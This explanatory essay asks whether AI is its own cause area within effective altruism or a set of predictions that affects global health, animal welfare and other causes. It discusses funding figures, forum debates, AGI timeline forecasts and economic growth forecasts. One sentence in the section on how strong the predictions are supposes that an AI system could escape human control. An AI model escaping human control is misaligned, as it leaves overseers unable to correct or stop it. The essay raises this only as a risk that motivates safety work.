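# Is AI a Separate Cause, or a Set of Predictions That Bears on Every Cause in Effective Altruism?

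## What is a cause area, and how did AI become one?

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reason to find out what helps others most, and then doing it. It is also the name of the movement around that project, which took shape in the late 2000s and now includes charities, research groups, grantmakers and many people who choose their careers on this basis. William MacAskill, a moral philosopher who co-founded the movement, told the political theorist Yascha Mounk in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* that the basic idea is uncontroversial and that the real questions are which causes, charities and careers it favors. Most donors never consider those questions. When MacAskill worked as a street fundraiser, passers-by would sign up on the spot to give ten pounds a month, though none of them would have bought shares in a company that way.

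Effective altruism (EA) groups the world's problems into cause areas, such as global health and animal welfare, to make choosing between them manageable. Cause areas also organise money and careers. Grantmakers hire a team for each, and EA members rate them in surveys. Cause prioritisation means comparing cause areas to decide where the next dollar or career would do the most good.

The rule for making that comparison is cause neutrality, which means choosing a cause by how much good you can do in it, with no prior loyalty to any. The EA Forum's entry *Cause neutrality* gives the standard example of a donor whose relative had dementia. If the donor values everyone's welfare equally, and dementia research is not the most effective way to help people, the family history is no reason to fund it. Neutrality does not settle what to value, so two neutral people can choose different causes. By the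 entry's reasoning, a donor who places special weight on the welfare of people with dementia might do best to fund the research.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Funders need a way to compare whole problems before they know much about any particular charity. Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker in EA, was known as Open Philanthropy until 2025. It uses three criteria, according to Wikipedia's article *Coefficient Giving*. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is whether others already give the problem adequate attention and resources. Tractability is the likelihood that a funder can contribute to significant progress.

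An example with invented numbers shows how the criteria combine. One disease destroys 10 million years of healthy life annually. The world spends $1 billion a year fighting it, and doubling that would remove a fifth of the harm. If the effect is proportional, an extra $1 million, a 0.1 percent increase, would remove 0.02 percent of the harm, saving 2,000 healthy years. A second disease destroys 1 million years annually, and doubling the spending on it would remove a tenth of the harm, but the world spends only $10 million a year on it. The same $1 million would be a 10 percent increase and would remove 1 percent of the harm, saving 10,000 healthy years. The money does five times as much good against the second disease, even though that disease is a tenth the size and half as tractable, because others spend a hundredth as much on it.

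This works because both diseases cost the same thing, years of human life. EA's main causes have no such common unit.

### Three headings

Global health and development came first. The news agency AFP traces the idea to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do with their money. Two years later MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, launched Giving What We Can, which asked people to give at least a tenth of their income to fight global poverty. This cause suits a donor who cares about people alive today, counts them equally wherever they live, and wants measured results before funding more of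 the same work. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky quoted GiveWell's estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, could prevent the loss of one year of life for roughly every $100.

Animal welfare needs a further moral premise, that a chicken's suffering matters. Karnofsky's organisation had estimated that campaigns to change the policies of food companies spared over 200 hens from cages for each dollar spent. If each hen's life is 25 percent better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, or one hen-year for a cent. Someone who values a hen-year as much as a human year would conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the bed nets. If a hen-year is worth a hundredth as much as a human year, the campaigns still do 100 times as much good, and if chickens do not suffer in a way that matters, the campaigns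 do none. Karnofsky thought the true value of a hen-year relative to a human year was unlikely to fall in the narrow range where the campaigns and the bed nets do about the same good per dollar.

The third heading is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Much of its appeal comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. If future people matter as much as present ones, and there could be vastly more of them, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction is enormously valuable. Nobody can run a trial on extinction, so the case relies on argument, historical analogy and probabilities estimated by judgement. Some supporters accept this openly. Karnofsky described people who would back work on the far future even if the arguments for it were more than 99 percent likely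 to be misguided, because the benefit would be so great if they were right.

These remain the main divisions. Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami and an EA proponent, told AFP that the three big causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, a slightly wider term that includes disasters short of extinction.

### From worldviews to budgets

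Karnofsky used the term "worldview" for the set of highly debatable beliefs that lies behind each heading and favours a certain kind of giving. A worldview mixes beliefs about facts, morality and method, such as how far to trust a rough calculation, and Karnofsky warned that these can be very hard to separate. Two funders might therefore disagree about existential risk because they hold different views on the moral claims of future people, or because they expect different things to happen.

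Karnofsky argued against a large foundation giving all its money to the most promising worldview, even though a funder who wants only to maximise expected value (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed) might do so. First, the uncertainty was deep, because intelligent people who knew the arguments for each worldview still rejected it. Second, returns diminished. Karnofsky guessed that in a field such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much.

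Suppose, as Karnofsky did, that a funder has ten worldviews to choose from and that one is five times as good as each of the others. Divide the budget into ten equal parts, and say that one part does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview and 5 units in the best. Suppose also that returns diminish, so that putting all ten parts into one worldview does only twice as much good as putting in one. Funding only the best worldview then does 10 units of good, while funding all ten equally does 14. Diversification does more good until the best worldview is nine times as good as the others, and beyond that concentration does more. At a hundredfold lead, concentration does 200 units and diversification does 109. Karnofsky conceded that a lead of orders of magnitude probably outweighs diminishing returns, so anyone who thinks a single cause has such a lead can reject the argument for diversification.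 Karnofsky replied that, all things considered, the plausible worldviews were roughly comparable in value.

A separate argument does not depend on that judgement. People with irreconcilable values who had to agree how to use their money before knowing which of them would be rich might well decide that whoever got most of it should put some into everyone's cause, up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich one would lose perhaps half of what their own cause could have achieved, and the others would gain far more. There were also practical reasons to fund several causes. Staff who already know a field let a foundation expand there quickly if it changes its mind, and an organisation active in several fields can advise donors with different convictions. Karnofsky did not apply any of this reasoning to an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to someone highly confident that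 one cause is far better than the rest.

The policy, called worldview diversification, shaped the institution. Karnofsky found a huge benefit in having one full-time person on each cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give informed feedback. The foundation tended to approve grants that looked strong by the standards of their own cause, with only a rough check against the alternatives. Karnofsky's *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018) describes dividing the capital itself into "buckets", one for each worldview. Effective Altruism Funds, a grantmaker, offers smaller donors a similar division. The entry *Effective Altruism Funds* lists its four funds as global health and development, animal welfare, the long-term future, and the infrastructure of EA itself. This arrangement lets a specialist in hen welfare work for years without having to argue that hens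 should take priority over preventing extinction, but it also gives that specialist little reason to keep up with what colleagues in another bucket believe about the future.

### How AI came in

AI became a concern in EA largely through rationalism, which AFP describes as an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He was already arguing in the 2000s that an AI far more intelligent than people might kill everyone. The two movements shared many members, a habit of reasoning in probabilities, and a conviction that preventing human extinction should be a top priority. EA then treated AI as one of several existential risks, alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The argument for working on each was that it might cause an immense loss and very few people were trying to prevent it.

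Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The two could arrive at different times, because AGI might exist for some years before it changed much, and a set of narrower systems might transform the economy and society without amounting to AGI. A person's timelines are the probabilities they give to either arriving by various dates. For example, someone might put 20 percent on AGI by 2030, 50 percent by 2036 and 10 percent on its not arriving this century. People with "short" timelines usually expect it within about ten years. AI safety is the technical and policy work that aims to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Someone who expects AGI very soon may still see no need for this work if they think AGI will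 be harmless.

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, recalled in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about AI risk, that the grants felt highly speculative, and that the field lacked both talent and a clear strategy. In 2016, Karnofsky gave AI as an example of a cause to which the foundation would give substantial money even though it thought the work would more likely than not have no impact. One early grant, of $250,000 in 2019, went to a side project by students connected with Stanford that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each.

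EA members were also changing causes well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that reports on surveys of the EA community, found in its 2019 results that 42 percent of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57 percent had left global poverty and 54 percent had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risk.

In 2016, Karnofsky guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year, over the next decade or so, could fund the best opportunities in a field like AI risk, and that returns would fall steeply beyond that. Coefficient Giving has since spent well above that figure. Its grants for technical AI safety alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger attributes the growth to more capable models, which made experimental safety research easier, so that the main shortage became money and people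 rather than useful ideas. AI, once grouped with other existential risks, now has its own fund at Coefficient Giving, Navigating Transformative AI, while a separate team handles biosecurity and pandemics.

### How large AI is within EA

AI's standing among causes depends on whether one counts attention or money. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the latest community survey, from 2024, which drew roughly 1,850 responses. Around 70 percent of respondents rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and around 70 percent said the same of global health and poverty. AI was slightly ahead as the single top cause. Global health dominated the early surveys, which began in 2015. Only AI and animal welfare have risen steadily since the survey first included them.

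Asked how EA should divide its resources, the same people gave nearly equal shares to longtermist causes and to near-term causes that help humans, and a smaller share to near-term causes that help animals:

| Type of cause | Average share, all respondents | Average share, highly engaged respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | 35.0% | 38.9% |
| Near-term, for humans | 36.6% | 29.6% |
| Near-term, for animals | 24.3% | 26.1% |

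Other causes received 10.0 percent on average. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because each average covers only the people who answered for that category. Engagement with EA predicted the answers far better than any demographic trait did, so a newcomer who meets the movement through its most active members will think AI is more important to EA than it is to the membership as a whole. The category "longtermist" is also a poor proxy for AI because it includes pandemics and nuclear war, and because it poorly describes people who expect AGI within ten years and want AI safety for the sake of people already alive.

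Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but does not direct it. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he denied that EA is AI safety. He said that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has received much more money than AI for many years.

The limited figures published for 2025 fit that statement. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants that year, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), compared with Coefficient Giving's $157 million for technical AI safety. The comparison is rough because Coefficient Giving also funds work on AI governance, and AI safety has other backers. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, for example, includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which plans to give $20–40 million. But global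 health funding is growing fast too. By the middle of 2026, GiveWell had committed over $400 million more, and it expected the year's total to approach or exceed $1 billion.

Estimates for the whole movement are less reliable. Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* initially reported that grants had fallen steadily since 2022 and that money was shifting from global health to AI. Readers pointed out missing grants and funders, and Jacco withdrew some of these observations, including the overall decline. There is also no agreed way to distinguish an EA funder from any other funder that supports the same charities. Jacco's quick breakdown of Coefficient Giving's published longtermist grants showed that AI was receiving more than it had over the previous five years or so, while other risks were receiving about the same.

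Is AI a problem like malaria or battery cages, to which a funder can assign a budget and a team? Or is it a set of predictions about the coming decades that funders of bed nets and hen welfare campaigns need as much as funders of AI safety do?

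## What does it mean to call AI a set of predictions?

In *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, Tobias Häberli (2025) described the effective altruism community as divided roughly into two camps. One works on AI safety because it believes transformative AI is coming, while the other works on global health, animal welfare or some other cause and plans as though it isn't coming. Häberli wanted more people to assume that AI will probably reshape the world over the next 10 to 15 years, and to ask what they should work on in that case.

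The demand concerns each project's theory of change, the chain of steps from its spending to its benefit. A charity that pays for girls to attend secondary school, for example, expects them to learn more, find better jobs and earn higher wages for forty years. The last two steps depend on the labour market of the 2040s and 2050s. Häberli argued that every cause should check whether such steps would still hold after transformative AI arrives, and that projects which fail the check are unlikely to be the best use of money. Häberli expressly denied that everyone should therefore work on AI safety. A charity whose project fails the check could look for a better one within the same cause.

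Nine months later, MacAskill (2025) put the idea more sharply in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He wrote that people get confused when they think of AI as a cause area instead of as "a certain set of predictions about the world" with implications for most things they might care about. For example, he suggested that in global development, someone who expects an AI-driven transformation could work out how to structure it so that the world's poorest people benefit. Toby Ord agreed in a reply that AI is more than a cause, because it affects how people should work on many causes, including pandemics and animal welfare.

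The essay *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. This is one observer's impression, but it fits the first camp. The second camp is harder to identify because a person's job does not reveal what they expect from AI. Häberli acknowledged in a footnote that many people expect transformative AI but work on something else for lack of skills or opportunity, and later agreed with a commenter that the division is not clear-cut. The 2024 community survey also suggests a good deal of overlap. Roughly 70 percent of respondents gave high priority to AI risks and roughly 70 percent to global health, so at least about 40 percent must have given high priority to both. The survey cannot show whether those people use their beliefs about AI when they think about malaria.

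### The same question before 2025

In an August 2022 forum post, *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*, freedomandutility pointed to the AGI forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and asked whether people working on other causes were ignoring it. The post suggested that the date of AGI might affect whether to donate now or later, since a donor who saves until 2050 is assuming that the money will still be useful then. It suggested that the date might also affect estimates of the danger from nuclear war or pandemics several decades ahead, and the choice between moving fast with more risk and pursuing slower, safer reforms.

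A staff member of the Against Malaria Foundation, posting as Sjlver and speaking personally, replied that AGI timelines did not matter in their daily work. Their job was to make bed net distributions more efficient and transparent, and AGI could not yet help with that. But the foundation closely followed other technologies, including vaccines, new insecticides and gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population such as mosquitoes.

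This is a good answer about the daily work, because a person can take a forecast fully into account and find that it changes nothing about what to do today. But the foundation's interest in vaccines suggests where the forecast would matter. A good enough vaccine would reduce the need for nets, and anyone who expects AI to speed up medical research should expect that vaccine sooner. So whoever decides how much to set aside for nets in 2035 has a reason to care about AI that the person delivering them this year does not.

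Others who replied to freedomandutility thought the neglect was real. Tristan Cook, who had modelled how timelines affect the relative value of quick and slow projects, had the impression that people in other causes mostly ignored the subject. Rockwell Schwartz, who worked on EA community building, knew which questions the timelines raised for that work but could not answer them from the estimates alone.

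In a rough note, Caleb Parikh of Effective Altruism Funds applied the same thought to global health programmes that help people mainly by raising their incomes. The standard example is deworming, where a charity treats children for intestinal worms partly in the hope that they will earn more as adults. Parikh reasoned that if AI goes well, industry will hand more and more of its work to AI systems and the economy will grow extremely fast. A small rise in a child's future wages might then matter much less. Parikh thought that even if the gains from deworming came on top of those from AI, a charity should be far less sure that it could predict its effects in such a strange economy.

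A critic replied that this requires believing that AI will go well for people on low incomes in developing countries in particular, and soon enough to affect the programme. Parikh answered that the industrial revolution had probably done more to lift poor countries out of poverty than any known health programme. The critic agreed that the effect was positive but pointed out that the gains had arrived slowly and indirectly. To be useful to a deworming charity, then, a forecast has to cover the date of AGI, how fast growth would follow, and when that growth would reach the households the charity serves.

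Another participant guessed that people in global health had barely discussed any of this, and blamed the habit of treating everything about AI as part of longtermism.

### Forecast, problem and tool

Part of the trouble is that "AI" can mean a forecast, which people in every cause might need to know, or a problem, which competes with other problems for staff and attention. *CEA Should Invest in Helping Altruists Navigate Advanced AI* (Leong, 2023) proposed that the Centre for Effective Altruism support discussion of how AI bears on various causes. A commenter replied that there are clear downsides when a central organisation moves strongly towards "a single cause area". Leong found this strange, since the proposal was to discuss many causes. Leong was talking about AI as a forecast, but the commenter seems to have understood it as a problem.

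People also use "AI" to mean a tool. A charity that trains primary school teachers in Malawi might use AI this way by giving the teachers a chatbot to help them prepare lessons. It might also decide against a training college that would take twenty years to repay its cost, because it expects AI to teach better than people do by then. That decision relies on a forecast, and the charity could make it without using AI. If its director resigned to work on preventing an AI catastrophe, that would be a change of cause, unlike the other two decisions.

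The criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability give the same result. A funder can apply all three to preventing an AI catastrophe, but it makes no sense to ask how neglected or tractable a forecast is, unless the question is about funding forecasters. A funder would judge a forecast by its accuracy, and a tool by whether it is worth its price for a particular job. Other AI problems could also count as causes. MacAskill lists several, such as the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power.

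The tutoring trials Häberli mentioned in the comments are examples of evidence about a tool. In a study of 800 students in Nigeria, 15- and 16-year-olds who studied English with Microsoft Copilot twice a week for six weeks reportedly gained the equivalent of two years of typical learning. In Ghana, the school network Rising Academies tested Rori, a maths tutor that runs on WhatsApp, with 637 pupils over eight months. Pupils who had the tutor improved by 5.13 points on a 35-question test, against 2.12 points for the others, a difference equal to about an extra year of learning. A quarter of the pupils dropped out of the study because they attended school irregularly, so the result may not hold for the children who are hardest to reach. Converting test scores into years of learning also makes any programme look more effective where an ordinary year of school teaches little.

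A funder can weigh these results without any opinion about AGI by comparing them with those of other education programmes. Another commenter pointed to the charity Imagine Worldwide, which gives children in Malawi tablets with software that adapts to each child's pace, apparently without AI. An analyst at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, estimated that the charity raises well-being through higher income 11 times as cost-effectively as handing out cash. An AI tutor would have to do better than that software to be worth choosing, and an education budget would pay for either one.

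Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* distinguishes AI tools from forecasts about AI. It describes enthusiasm in this field as ranging from focused improvements in health care to visions of a transformed, prosperous world. For the tools, it gives the conventional advice that funders should pay for the local infrastructure and staff that make them usable, and should not favour a project just because it is new.

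### One forecast for every budget

A forecast describes the world every project has to operate in. If a foundation believes AI has an even chance of transforming the economy by 2036, that chance is the same for its AI team and its malaria team. If it lets the two teams assume different chances, it will waste money, and this can happen whichever team is right.

Suppose a foundation has a pandemic team and a malaria team, which both measure results in healthy years of life. Each team chooses between a quick project and a slow one. Each quick project saves 100 years whatever happens with AI. The slow projects save nothing if AI transforms the world first. Otherwise, the pandemic team's slow project saves 150 years and the malaria team's saves 110. The pandemic team puts the chance of transformation at 50 percent, so its slow project is worth 75 years on average, and it picks its quick project.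 The malaria team ignores AI, so it picks its slow project.

| Choice | Years saved without transformation | Years saved with transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Quick pandemic project, slow malaria project | 210 | 100 |
| Slow pandemic project, quick malaria project | 250 | 100 |

The teams chose the first row. If each had done the opposite, the foundation would have saved 40 more years without a transformation and no fewer with one. No single probability justifies both choices, because the pandemic team's makes sense only if the chance of transformation is above one in three, and the malaria team's only if it is below one in eleven.

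This argument applies to a person or a shared budget, but not to a whole movement, whose members can disagree about AI. It also applies only when both teams are forecasting the same event. An AI safety team may care most about when a company first builds AGI, while a malaria team cares about when health services improve in rural Malawi. A funder could, without contradiction, give the first event a 50 percent chance by 2036 and the second a 10 percent chance.

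Sharmake, a commenter on the 2022 question, argued that charities outside AI should deliberately ignore timelines and plan for a normal future. In Sharmake's view, runaway change driven by AI would break any model and might never happen, so these charities serve as a hedge. The advice is sound when a charity's options would all do equally well, or equally badly, in a transformed world, because then only their results in a normal future differ. But it is bad advice for the malaria team in the example, which would gain 10 years in a normal future by choosing the slow project and lose 100 in a transformed one.

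In the same discussion, Cook mentioned a different reason for separate treatment. As Cook understood it, Open Philanthropy's global health team relied on more common-sense ways of doing good than the longtermist team did, and perhaps on different values too. This fits Karnofsky's idea of a worldview. A funder who distrusts speculative arguments can reasonably reserve money for work that does not need them. But a funder who distrusts a forecast has reason to be less confident in it everywhere, including in the AI team. The AI team may still be worth having, since a 10 percent chance of catastrophe could be reason enough to try to prevent one.

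People who share a forecast can still choose different causes. Patrick Hoang, a first-year university student, told Häberli that they put the chance of AI able to do AI research on its own at 25 percent by 2040 and 50 percent by 2060. Rushing into the field would be worthwhile if AGI came soon, but if it came late, Hoang would have shallow skills and little experience. Hoang preferred to stay on course and switch if even conservative forecasters came to expect AGI before 2040. Someone with the same probabilities and a doctorate in machine learning might well enter the field right away.

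People can also disagree because their values differ. Vasco Grilo, who gives great weight to the suffering of shrimp, replied that paying to have them stunned before slaughter would keep about half its cost-effectiveness even if the world were certain to end in ten years. By Grilo's estimates, it would still be far more cost-effective than the best work in AI safety. Another commenter, Yanni Kyriacos, worked on AI safety but would otherwise have chosen animal welfare projects that produce results within five years. One would expect someone who takes short timelines seriously to prefer projects that produce results so soon, whatever cause they work on.

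### Is the forecast too vague to use?

Even people who accept all this may doubt that a charity can use the forecast. Minh Nguyen argued in the 2022 discussion that people didn't agree on what AGI would do, and that a quantitative prediction of its effect on other causes was a long way off. Producing one would take large teams of economists, doctors and policy analysts who also understood AI. Nguyen added that if EA had existed in 1950, fear of nuclear war would have dominated it for 40 years at the expense of other research.

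The nuclear comparison is a good argument against giving one danger all the money, but a weaker argument for leaving that danger out of other plans. A health charity in 1950 that feared a nuclear war within twenty years could have favoured clinics that would treat patients at once over projects expected to bring benefits in 1980. When no war came, it would have lost only the extra good the later projects would have done. A charity that ignores AI is also relying on a forecast. It assumes that AI will make no difference to its work, which is a much more precise prediction than the evidence allows.

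Vagueness is a bigger obstacle when nobody can tell whether AI makes a project more valuable or less. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck rejected the rule of thumb that AI makes other work useless, as well as milder rules, such as that AI halves its value. A project might become more valuable if AI makes the problem it addresses worse, or raises the stakes of decisions people make now. Clatterbuck called working this out "complicated, tricky, and necessary". Until somebody has done it for a particular project, a charity may reasonably keep its estimate of the project's value but be less sure of it. If two projects look equally good, the charity can then favor the one that delivers within three years, because its value depends less on how AI changes things.

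DPiepgrass, a commenter on Häberli's post, thought that individuals in global health could not be expected to predict how the world will change when the possible outcomes range from extinction to utopia. DPiepgrass wanted detailed shared models of the broad changes, which specialists could then apply to their own fields. This seems right, and charities already handle other large uncertainties this way. For example, a bed net charity does not build its own climate model to predict where mosquitoes will spread.

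Some of that work has begun. Rethink Priorities' *What does AI progress mean for health systems in low- and middle-income countries?* compares the bottlenecks in those systems with what AI might plausibly relieve over the next two to five years. The researcher chose that window because predictions about it are "at least somewhat grounded". That is defensible, but the window is well short of the 10 to 15 years Häberli had in mind. The study is therefore more informative about AI as a tool than about whether a programme with a thirty-year payoff still makes sense.

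A commenter called Joseph thought Häberli's example of the tutoring trials mixed up two very different subjects, chatbots that teach and the general intelligence that worries AI safety researchers. Joseph borrowed a comparison from the book *AI Snake Oil*, which imagines a world with only one word, "vehicle", for everything from bicycles to spacecraft. People there argue about whether vehicles harm the environment without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks.

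Häberli replied that extrapolating from the language models behind chatbots is useful because they play a key role in the path towards AGI, though tying the discussion too closely to current models can mislead. More importantly, the post relied on the limited claim that AI will change the world in significant ways fairly soon. It did not assume superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, or a world changed beyond recognition. Häberli considered those outcomes less likely and harder to foresee, and mainly wanted to reach people who already accepted the limited claim but acted as if they did not. For education, this meant taking seriously the possibility that AI will soon teach better than every human teacher, as well as testing current AI tutors. Joseph found this very reasonable.

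The limited claim is easier to accept. Another commenter, Forumite, gave a long list of reasons to doubt that transformative AI was near, yet found big productivity gains in knowledge work very plausible. That prospect may be enough reason to change a programme that trains young people for office jobs. But a weaker claim is useful for fewer decisions. Office productivity gains have little bearing on a campaign against battery cages, which would need a more specific forecast, perhaps about the price of meat grown from cells, before it changed its plans.

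*The future will be weirder than that* argues against the limited claim. It considers only two futures plausible: either AI progress slows down, or superintelligent AI makes the future radically strange, with digital minds, molecular machines and probes that copy themselves. It rejects as implausible a middle ground in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming persists. If that is right, an animal charity that plans for more efficient, AI-run farms is preparing for a world that will not exist. The charity would still need a forecast, but one that divides the probability between business as usual and something far stranger. The essay may dismiss the middle ground too quickly, though, because even ten years of AI-run farms before anything stranger happened would be long enough to affect many billions of animals.

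## How strong are the predictions?

The belief that AI will soon transform the world combines four predictions: that AGI-level systems will arrive soon, that the economy and its institutions will change fast afterwards, that the result will be either very good or catastrophic, and that the benefits will reach some people more than others. Some of these could come true without the others. AGI could arrive in 2029 and take forty years to change farming in Malawi, or it could double incomes in California within a decade and leave Malawi as poor as before.

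Work on AI safety depends mainly on predictions about when AGI will arrive and how likely a catastrophe is. It hardly depends on predictions about economic growth, because an AI system could escape human control without first raising anyone's income. Global health and development depends more on how fast change spreads and who benefits. Animal welfare depends most on how soon AI changes the cost of raising animals or replacing them, and who makes decisions about farming by then. Work on pandemics depends on when AI can help someone design a virus or a vaccine, which may happen well before AGI. Extinction would end the benefits of all these causes, so each depends to some extent on how likely extinction is.

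### When AGI arrives

Two co-founders of Google DeepMind have made prominent forecasts of different events. One of them, Shane Legg, forecasts "minimal" AGI, roughly a system that can do the kinds of thinking most people can do. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with an existing estimate of a 50 percent chance by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

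Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" to mean a system with every cognitive ability people have, including those of the greatest scientists. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In January 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years. A few months later he predicted it would arrive in about 2030, and in October he said two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has acknowledged using urgent language partly so that governments and the public take the technology more seriously, so his dates call for some caution. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing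 critic of the AI industry, compared the two earlier predictions in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026). Marcus agreed with the January prediction and expects no AGI this decade.

The forecasting site Metaculus defines a "weakly general" AI as one that can, among other things, do well on the maths section of a US college entrance exam and play the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In October 2026, the median forecast for its arrival was September 2027. For a harder question on the same site, the system must physically assemble a model car and pass a two-hour conversation test.

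AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it ran its latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The answers depend heavily on the wording. Some questions ask when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others ask when it will be possible to automate every occupation. The median dates were 56 years apart, though one would expect them to be similar, and the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Only 10 percent of the people invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. There may also be a bias the other way, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may over-represent researchers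 who are optimistic about their field.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Under its demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The experts also gave dates for AGI, assuming that this happens. Combining those dates with the 80 percent figure gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

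| Forecasters | What has to happen | Earlier median | Latest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, harder question | AI passes tests of knowledge, conversation and physical assembly | 2032–33 (most of 2025) | November 2030 (October 2026) |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 (2023) | 2042 (December 2024) |
| AI Impacts survey | Every occupation can be automated | 2116 (2023) | 2098 (December 2024) |
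| LEAP experts | AI outperforms top professionals at desk work | not asked | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (May 2026) |

The later dates deserve somewhat less weight because the same kinds of forecasters have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In the December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI solving an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially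 help to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published its models' solution to one.

But most jobs, unlike maths problems, don't produce answers that a computer can check. Hassabis still lists learning from experience, memory and consistency among the things AI lacks. And not every forecast has underestimated the pace of progress. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI, and that date has passed.

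### How fast the economy changes

The most dramatic growth forecasts rely on a feedback loop. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as the world economy growing more than 30 percent a year, which would double it in under three years. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. If AI could replace human workers, including researchers, companies could turn extra output into more AI workers, and growth could accelerate again. Hassabis expects change on a similar scale, which he describes in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* as ten times the industrial revolution at ten times the speed.

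Economists expect far less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that 69 leading economists expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5 percent a year up to 2050. They gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. The median economist thought this scenario would raise growth only to 3.5 percent. They were very unsure, with a typical range for 2050 of 1 to 7 percent, but even 7 percent is far below explosive growth.

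The economists and Davidson disagree about what AGI would do as well as when it will come. On Metaculus, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4 percent a year, though only 35 people have answered. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a similar dispute over what would happen if AI automated AI research. Some expect this to transform the economy, and others doubt the effects would be so dramatic.

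Growth so far fits the economists' view better. Todd underestimated how quickly several capabilities would improve but correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026. Even a jump in GDP would be hard to interpret, because a new data centre adds to output when a company builds it, whether or not it later makes anyone more productive. A rise in output per hour of work would be a better sign that AI was letting the average worker do much more.

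This is a reason not to assume that the economy will change as fast as benchmark scores improve. It does not refute Davidson, whose loop needs AI that can replace most workers.

### What interest rates suggest

Financial markets provide a different kind of evidence, because investors lose money when they are wrong. *AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, argued that anyone who expects transformative AI has less reason to save. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years would rather spend more now, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have nothing to save for. If many investors expected either outcome, borrowers would have to pay more to attract their savings, and long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. Rates were low, so the paper concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

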